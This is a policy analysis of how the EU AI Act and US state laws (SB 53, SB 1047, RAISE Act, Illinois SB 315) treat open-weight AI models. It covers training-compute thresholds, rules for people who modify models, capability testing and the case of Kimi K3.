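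Designation works poorly for open models because a provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. If that happens a month after release, a closed provider can still add filters or suspend access, but the publisher of an open model would have to start mitigating the risks of files that others have already copied.

### Counting to 10²⁵

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate compute, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For some large language models, it accepts the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token. This formula is meant for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models it makes more sense to count only the active parameters, although the Commission's formula uses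 the total.

A model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 6 × 49 billion = 2.94 × 10¹¹ operations for each training token. It reaches 10²⁵ operations after 10²⁵ ÷ (2.94 × 10¹¹) ≈ 34 trillion tokens. That is not an unusual amount of text. Two of the small models that the Commission uses as examples, each with fewer than two billion parameters, were trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it covers a single training run and the legal count is wider. The Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training (the first and largest training run), fine-tuning, and the training of any older weights that went into the model. The total also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, if the data are not publicly accessible. If a developer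 generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

Several things stay out of the count:

- testing the model for diagnostic purposes,
- research experiments that only taught the developer something,
- training a separate reward model, which scores answers during later training,
- training the larger model that a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

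Suppose the developer of the 49-billion model stops pre-training at 30 trillion tokens. It has used 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% below the 10²⁵ threshold. It then uses a model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of exercises with solutions, and trains on the best trillion. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per active parameter, a third of what training takes, so generating the exercises takes 9.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training on the best trillion adds 2.9 × 10²³. The total is 1.01 × 10²⁵, so the model is now presumed to have systemic risk.

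If the developer had published those exercises, the compute for writing them would not count, and the total would be 9.1 × 10²⁴. The Commission excludes this compute because public synthetic data is hard to tell from other public text. Publishing synthetic data can therefore bring a model back under the threshold without changing its capabilities.

The 30% margin also leaves room for dispute near the threshold, apart from the larger question of whether compute is a good guide to danger. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

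### People who modify a model, and people who sell nothing

Under the European Commission's approach, someone who modifies a published model can become the provider of the modified version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 49-billion-parameter model at 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 11 trillion further training tokens. A hobbyist who adapts a downloaded model for a few hundred euros uses far less.

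The compute test suits its purpose badly, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing and may change its systemic risk a great deal. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat someone who strips the safeguards from a dangerous model as its provider, but the Commission's published reasoning suggests it would not. It justifies the test by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of modifications that large. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so a publisher of weights would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

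The Act leaves another gap for developers who sell nothing, because its duties for models begin only with commercial supply. A public authority or non-profit can still be a provider, and the Commission gives the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission dropped several models from its reference examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research. It considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

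A non-profit laboratory that releases a near-frontier model for free could cite this footnote in its defence. But a remark about choosing examples is weak authority, and the Commission would have good reason to read "commercial activity" broadly for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The Article 55 duties once the weights are public

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists what providers of systemic-risk models must do. They must

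- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, its placing on the market or its use,
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay,
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The European Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout a model's life, including while people use it. For open weights, the publisher can carry out part of each duty, but most duties also have a part that becomes impossible after release.

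| Duty | Before release | After release | Impossible after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | Yes, including versions without safeguards | Yes, and outsiders can join in | Nothing |
| Assessing risks | Yes, as a forecast | In part, from public reports and research | Observing private use |
| Mitigating risks | Yes, up to delaying or cancelling the release | Only through new versions and warnings | Changing or recalling copies |
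| Reporting incidents | Yes, for incidents during development | Those the publisher hears about or sees on its own servers | Detecting incidents on private copies |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For unreleased models and hosted services | Protecting the published weights |

Evaluation is the easiest duty for an open publisher to meet, because the publisher can finish it before releasing the weights. Article 55 does not specify that testers must try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, but a publisher that tested only the version with safeguards intact would learn little about the version attackers will use. Openness helps evaluation after release, since any laboratory can test the model without permission.

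The order of events matters most for mitigation. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, offer the model through an API for a few weeks, or warn the makers of vulnerable software. Z.ai took a step of this kind when it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents but does not specify how hard they must look for them. The publisher of an open model can set up a contact address, follow the news and monitor its own paid service, but it will not learn of a fraud run on a private computer unless the victim or the police trace it to the model. The Commission also counts the theft of a model's weights as a possible serious incident, which makes no sense for weights that anyone may download.

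The cybersecurity duty can be reconciled with open release. According to the guidelines, recital 115 calls for protection throughout the model's life "if appropriate". Securing weights that are already public would not be appropriate, so the sensible reading is that the duty covers them until release. The duty matters a good deal before then, because a thief could otherwise take the model before the developer had tested it.

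The Act's wording suggests that a systemic-risk model can lawfully be released openly. Article 53(2) takes the exception away from open models with systemic risk, and recital 104 explains what happens to them. Neither passage would have much purpose if nobody could lawfully publish such a model. This counts against a strict reading in which open release is unlawful because a publisher who cannot monitor or correct its model fails to mitigate risk continuously.

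A better reading is that the publisher must do before release whatever it will be unable to do afterwards. Its testing would then have to be more thorough than a closed competitor's, because it cannot recall the weights to fix a risk it missed. If the testing found a grave risk that the publisher could not reduce before release, it should not publish the weights. The Act does not set the level of risk at which this applies.

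Most providers rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Act lets them use to show compliance until there are formal standards. Providers who do not follow it must show compliance by other means. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. It gives open and closed providers the same advice.

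### Kimi K3

The largest test of these rules so far is Kimi K3, a model Moonshot AI released in July 2026. *Scientific American's China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights ten days after the launch, or nine by some accounts. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes.

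K3 is probably on the EU market. Moonshot sells subscriptions to it, so the setting is commercial, and it posted the weights on Hugging Face. The European Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository of this kind as an example of placing it on the market. If Moonshot had clearly excluded use in the EU, a European company that obtained K3 elsewhere and sold a product based on it in the EU could count as the provider instead, with duties for a model it had not trained.

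Moonshot's training compute for K3 is very likely above the threshold. According to the newsletter Roo, K3 activates 104 billion parameters for each token. By the same arithmetic as before, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after 16 trillion tokens, barely more than the public Swiss project Apertus used for a much smaller model. With 36 trillion tokens, as in the Commission's small examples, K3 would have used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training alone. These figures are estimates from the model's size, and K3's legal status depends on Moonshot's own count. If that count is above the threshold, Moonshot should have notified the Commission during training or even before it started.

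Moonshot could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that K3 does not match the most advanced models. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models in hacking, which supports that argument. Moonshot's own marketing would not help, since the download page as it stood before the release, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), describes a model "designed for frontier intelligence".

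The licence matters only if K3 does not have systemic risk, and reports of its terms conflict. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) calls it a modified version of the MIT licence, which is short and very permissive. Roo reports that it is a new licence with a commercial threshold, unlike the licence for the earlier Kimi K2. Roo's account is more specific.

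The difference would decide whether K3 could ever use the exception. The K2 licence, quoted in Willison (2026), *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, required businesses with 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their products. The Commission allows attribution conditions, so K2's clause might pass. If K3's threshold instead requires large businesses to obtain further permission, its licence is not free and open-source, and Moonshot would have all four ordinary duties even if the model had no systemic risk.

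If K3 has systemic risk, Moonshot also needs a representative in the EU and must meet the Article 55 duties, most of which were due before the end of July. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the classification, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

### The first information requests

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall models. It describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for when talks are not enough. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but K3 is too recent to qualify for this extension.

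The AI Office soon used its formal powers. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it sent its first requests for information on 29 August, in two sets. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

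The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal talks. This set is more relevant to ordinary open releases, because the training summary and the copyright policy are the duties that still apply to open providers. A developer that believed an open licence exempted it from the whole Act could have received one.

If the answers to these requests are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, and it does not need to ask for access if the weights are open. It does not seem to have fined any model provider as of early October 2026, only two months after these powers began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million ceiling therefore applies to every provider with a turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory with no revenue.

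Complaints may add to the Commission's information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened just before the enforcement powers began, lets businesses that build on a model report its provider for breaking Articles 53 to 55. These businesses are well placed to notice missing documentation, but one that depends on a free model has little reason to start a dispute with its provider.

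The most serious doubt about the scheme is whether the EU can enforce it against publishers outside Europe. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, an opinion article from April, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues that the EU has no leverage over a developer that has no European assets or revenue and whose model is already on the internet. He cites as a precedent the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which has refused to pay about €100 million in fines from five EU regulators. He counts Kimi among the models entirely beyond the EU's reach.

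His argument is overstated for a company that sells subscriptions and has, or hopes to get, European customers, because the Commission can threaten the paid service even when it cannot recall the files. It is much stronger for a developer that only publishes weights. A recall order could at most get the files removed from the main repositories, and European businesses could keep using the copies they had. Those businesses would not take over the publisher's systemic-risk duties merely by using the model, so nobody within the Commission's reach would have to carry them out.

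## Training compute, capability tests and reach as measures of risk

A law that withdraws an exemption from dangerous models needs a way to identify them. The AI Act relies mainly on training compute and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators could also test what a model can do, or count the people who use it. Any of these measures can wrongly flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. They also become available at different times, which matters for an open release because nobody can take it back.

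Of the three measures, training compute can be known earliest, often before there are any weights to publish. It is also easy to check, using arithmetic and the developer's records, without running the model. The European Commission acknowledges in its July 2025 guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities, but considers it the most suitable one for now.

### How fast compute drifts away from capability

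Developers keep finding better methods and training data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Suppose an ability took 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU adopted the threshold. If efficiency improves threefold each year, two years later the same ability takes a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it improves sixfold each year, the ability takes a thirty-sixth, about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

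The figure of three comes from a 2024 paper on models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number per model. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore keep C constant while log F falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 1.77 a year, which means dividing the compute by e^1.77, or roughly six.

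The weak point is k, which is estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models in each. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold improvement per year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold improvement. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50 times, where 1 means no improvement.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a different method and gets higher figures. For each level of ability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and draws a line through them. The lines imply a 16- to 60-fold improvement each year, depending on how they are averaged. The author expects a 20-fold improvement over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. This method measures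 how little compute latecomers need to catch up, which is closer to the situation of most open-weight developers.

Trend lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models, and one mentioned in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* implied a 30,000-fold improvement per year. The newsletter collects estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and offers a guess of 10, with a range of 2 to 50.

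| Assumed improvement per year | Where the figure comes from | Compute for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 paper on 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 20 times | MIRI | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |

These estimates are not independent, because MIRI uses Epoch's compute figures and Ho works at Epoch. They are good evidence that the threshold is drifting but poor evidence of how fast. The speed matters because the Commission ordinarily regards a model as general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP. At MIRI's rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would be available two years later in models that the Commission would not normally consider subject to the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

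The earlier comparison of GPT-4 with gpt-oss-120b shows the drift without these statistics, since gpt-oss-120b scored higher with less than a quarter of the compute. If OpenAI published GPT-4's weights, the Act would presume systemic risk, a false alarm given how many better models people can already download. The presumption does not apply to gpt-oss-120b. No ability threshold could justify imposing the duties on the weaker model but not the stronger one.

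### Abilities that the compute count leaves out

Distillation makes the drift worse, because the larger model's compute is not counted. Epoch's newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated for about 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could distill a model trained with 10²⁵ operations into one trained with 3 × 10²³. That ratio may well not hold today, since DistilBERT was tiny by current standards. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data, so their estimate of six does not account for distillation.

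Users can also make up for modest training by using more compute when they run the model. A model that works through a problem at length, or tries it many times and keeps the best answer, does better than the same model answering immediately. The training total does not include this compute. The company that hosts a closed model can limit how long it works on a request, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model for as long as they can pay for the electricity.

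Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so the rules on systemic risk do not apply to narrow biological models at any level of compute. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that used 10²⁴ FLOP to learn chess or weather patterns. It is not general-purpose because it cannot produce language, or images or video from text, and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission would presumably treat a model that works only with DNA or proteins the same way.

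Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute published with open weights in 2025, is a model of this kind. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which by the rule of thumb took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scientists have used models from the same family to design viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Those viruses don't endanger people, and Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. But the compute threshold would not cover a future model of this kind that could help someone design a dangerous virus, and neither would a commerciality test if a non-profit gave the model away.

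Lawmakers can deal with this by setting a separate threshold. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. That would have covered Evo 2, but also many biological models that could do little harm.

### Why the threshold is still 10²⁵

Whether the EU should raise or lower its training compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch models with a particular ability, such as breaking into hospital computers, it should be lowered, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute every year. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which developers train with more and more compute, so by that definition the threshold should be raised.

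Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that explains the Act, while some estimates suggest that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ within a few years. France and Germany asked for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, the regulatory news service MLex reported in 2025. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025.

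The Commission does not seem to have updated the threshold since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the Commission still had not committed to a change by April. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The amending law of July 2026 left the threshold unchanged, and as of early October there is no sign of a delegated act, which the Commission would use to change it.

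The Commission can't wait indefinitely, because Article 51, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, obliges it to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the presumption would probably no longer cover Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model discussed so far, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in pre-training by the earlier estimate. The Commission could still designate K3, but the model's files are already public. Lowering the threshold to 2.8 × 10²³ would cover even Apertus, the much weaker Swiss model.

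### The one-third rule for people who modify a model

People who modify a published model ordinarily become its provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances, and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications reach the threshold today.

The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed number would have been harder on people who adapt large models. If a modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models.

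This fallback can be stricter than the rule it replaces. If K3 took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third of that is 7.3 × 10²⁴. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify K3 would not become a provider if Moonshot had told it the original figure, but would become one if it could not find out.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and another company trains it further with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The new version took 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which would trigger the presumption if one developer had done all the training. But the added training is only 31% of the original, so the second company is not ordinarily a provider, and the laboratory did not train the new version. A third company could then add another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

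More seriously, the threshold of a third of the original compute misses the removal of a model's safeguards, which takes far less. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that changes by later developers can make rules on the original developers ineffective. One remedy they consider is to place obligations directly on those who modify models. Such obligations would work for identifiable companies, but much less well for an anonymous account that uploads a model without its safeguards.

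The false alarms are less serious. A company that takes an open model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP and uses another 8 × 10²² to train it on Finnish becomes a provider because it has used 40% of the original compute, even if the model's only new ability is Finnish. The company has to document only the modification, so the burden is small.

### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests measure the dangers a risk rule targets more directly than training compute or reach. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that a rigid compute threshold captures harmless models and misses efficient but dangerous ones. He proposes that regulators instead control specific abilities demonstrated in rigorous tests, such as consistently turning serious software flaws into working attacks. A regulator could use the same test on a chatbot and a small specialised model.

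The tests vary widely in cost and in what they prove. The cheapest consist of questions for the model to answer. De Gregorio reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored over 90% on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, though he accepts that such tests have limits. A rule based on that score could easily produce a false alarm, because a model that knows the right answers may still be unable to carry out an attack. In the biology trial described earlier, the leading models of mid-2025 gave beginners no significant advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks.

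Practical tasks are better evidence. Ten of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost less than $500 in computing, at $46 a run. Most of the expense is building the networks and paying people who can interpret the results. Trials with human participants cost far more. The biology trial offered its participants a total of nearly 24,000 laboratory hours but was still too small to settle the question.

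A company that has spent millions on training can pay for most of this. A university could probably afford the questions and the practical tasks, but not a trial of that size. A hobbyist who spent a few hundred euros adapting a downloaded model can afford almost nothing. The gift-economy argument is strongest here, because a duty to test would cost more than the work itself. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, states that assessing systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources". It also recognises the advantages of sharing test methods. Such sharing would help small publishers most.

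Someone also has to run the tests before the weights are public. The developer can test earliest, but has a reason to hope for a low score. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), since August the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, but the Act does not make publishers wait for its approval. Public institutes have the expertise and no stake in the result, but the British and American institutes published their findings on GLM-5.2 in July, after Z.ai had released the weights in June. The findings could still warn defenders, but came too late to affect the release.

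De Gregorio wants governments to invest in public testing bodies, which would also remove most of the cost for non-commercial publishers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a register, which would be cheaper. Developers of the most capable models would report each model's training compute and any test results to the government before deployment. They would not need a licence, and would mostly report information they already have. The authorities would know that a release was coming, but not whether the developer had tested the model properly.

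Testing properly is the hardest part. Ho and colleagues note that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it uses while answering. The AI Security Institute makes five attempts at each short task, which is enough to estimate an average across the tasks but not to decide whether a model can do one particular dangerous thing. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail all five attempts 77% of the time. An attacker who can make 50 attempts, and can see when one works, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. At $46 an attempt, the 50 attempts would cost $2,300.

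A weak test can miss a dangerous model, and this is worse for open weights because attackers can keep improving the model's performance for years. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, notes that systemic risk may depend on a model's capability, how its developer releases it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. Before an open release, testers should therefore remove the model's safeguards, give it good tools, and treat its score as the minimum it can achieve.

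### Counting the users

Reach, meaning how many people use a release, is one of the grounds on which the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII of the AI Act. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is another criterion. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes a model's reach as one source of its impact.

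Counting registered users suits a company that sells accounts, but someone who downloads a set of weights may not register with anybody. The publisher of a very popular open model could therefore truthfully report that it has no registered business users. Download counts are a poor substitute, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and copies passed on by other routes go uncounted. A single download can also end up in a product with a million customers or sit unused on a disk.

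Quantity is easier to use as a measure in some other laws. McKernon and colleagues cite the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which requires a company to register any substance it makes or imports in amounts above one tonne a year. A chemical company decides how many tonnes to make and can stop production, whereas the publisher of an open model decides only whether to release it and learns its reach afterwards, if at all.

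A small model that 15,000 European companies use to sort their email would exceed the limit for business users and be wrongly flagged as a risk, though its worst likely failure is a lost message. A model that helps to write ransomware and has 200 downloads would fall far below the limit, even if a criminal gang had downloaded it.

For accidents such as Log4j, though, reach is a better guide than training compute or capability tests. It also suits duties that a publisher can carry out after release, such as receiving reports of flaws, publishing corrected versions and warning businesses that use the release. It is the wrong trigger for tests required before publication, unless the publisher can forecast how many people will use the release. Moonshot could have done so for K3 because its earlier models already had many users, but a new publisher usually can't.

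## Revenue, openness and national origin as tests in United States policy

None of the main American rules on advanced AI exempts a release because it is free. California, New York and Illinois base their rules on a model's training compute and its developer's total revenue. Federal policy has mostly depended on whether a model's weights are open and, since the summer of 2026, whether its developer is American.

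### Compute and revenue in three states

The three state laws use the same two thresholds. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, provides the text of the oldest in *California SB 53* (2025). That law, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and a frontier developer as someone who uses that much compute to train one. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

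Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally. Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

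A frontier developer below the revenue floor has far fewer duties. It must publish a short report giving its website, a contact, and the model's release date, supported languages and formats, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The report does not have to describe the model's dangers. The developer must also report serious incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

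The laws provide few ways to enforce even these duties. California's fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. So do the fines in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations. However, California lets employees sue a frontier developer of any size that punishes them for reporting a danger.

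The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which adds a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only developers above the $500 million floor need an audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The version that the state Senate passed starts the audits in 2028 and bars developers from tying the auditor's fee to the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

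Suppose a new laboratory raises $2 billion from investors, spends $300 million on training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and publishes the weights. Its revenue is $40 million a year. In all three states it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to assess the model for catastrophic risk, even if no other model is as capable. If its revenue passes $500 million the next year, the full duties begin the year after that, long after the laboratory published the weights.

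California's legislature knew about this gap. In the opening findings of SB 53, it said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. A California Assembly committee, analysing an earlier draft with a floor of $100 million, said the reason for having any floor was to protect startups.

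For today's open models, the compute threshold matters more than the revenue floor. By the earlier estimate, Kimi K3 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training, less than a quarter of the states' threshold, so Moonshot's revenue is probably irrelevant. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer because of its closed models, but gpt-oss-120b took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations and is not a frontier model, so OpenAI could publish it in California without any of these duties.

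The revenue floor counts all of a developer's income, not just what the release earns, so it avoids the Cyber Resilience Act's loophole for rich companies that profit indirectly from free software. It also fits the consideration argument fairly well, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to insure a free model.

Gross revenue is an odd measure of whether a developer is commercial. A private university with a large hospital can take in more than $500 million a year. As SB 53 is worded, that university would be a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model and gave it away, while a startup that earned $400 million a year selling a similar model would not. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI. This exemption is the closest any of these laws comes to a commerciality test, but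 it would not cover a university in Boston whose model was running in New York.

None of the three states exempts a model because it has an open licence. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify, so publishing weights requires the same report as opening a paid service. SB 53 makes one allowance for open releases by requiring the framework to cover the security of only unreleased weights, which avoids the AI Act's awkward duty to protect files that anyone may download.

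The laws rarely apply to people who modify a published model. The compute used for the original training counts towards the modified model's total, but someone becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. A company could therefore add 9 × 10²⁵ operations to somebody else's frontier model and have no duties under them, although the AI Act's one-third rule could make it a provider.

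### The vetoed bill without a revenue floor

The California Legislature first tried a rule that did not depend on the developer's income. It passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A startup or charity that spent that much would have had the same duties as Google.

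The duties were also heavier than those in SB 53. Before training a model, the developer needed a written safety protocol, a testing procedure and the ability to shut the model down. It could not release a model for either commercial or public use if the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

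SB 1047 required the original developer to consider most of the copies that others would make. The bill called these "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill expressly defined to include removing safeguards. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also became a developer, while those who used less had no duties.

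For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that cutoff is 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's third. For modifications below the cutoff, the European Commission's guidelines only imply that the original provider should foresee them, whereas SB 1047 would have required the provider to plan for them. Read literally, one badly drafted clause in SB 1047 counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This would have excluded copies whose safeguards had been removed cheaply, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

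The shutdown duty particularly alarmed open-source programmers. It covered only training runs and copies that the developer controlled, so after an open release it would have applied only to the developer's own servers. The California Assembly committee that later analysed SB 53 assured programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. The bill mainly regulated the period before release.

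In his veto message, Newsom objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a good objection to relying on compute, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and added a revenue floor. It therefore covers fewer developers than the bill he vetoed.

| Law | Status | Condition on the model | Condition on the developer | Yearly outside audit |
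|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute | None | From 2026 |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | None |
| RAISE Act, New York | In force from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | None |
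| SB 315, Illinois | In force from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue for the main duties | From 2028 |

New York made the same change within a single law. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. The legislature replaced this test with the revenue floor in 2026. Revenue indicates little about what a model can do, whereas spending on compute is at least a rough guide. A laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue would have been covered by the original act but falls outside the main duties of the amended one.

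### Watching instead of restricting

Federal policy first focused on openness. The 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to examine the risks of open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

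Many commenters had asked for something like this. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) called the distinction between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary and stressed that open models are useful to non-profits like the institute.

Monitoring open weights often produces evidence of harm too late for the government to contain the model, because people already have the files. The evidence can then inform only decisions about the next model. The best closed models provide one useful early signal, since open models have recently matched their abilities after roughly four to seven months. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in March, an open model may have it by autumn. Someone needs the power to act in those months, but the NTIA's report did not give anyone that power.

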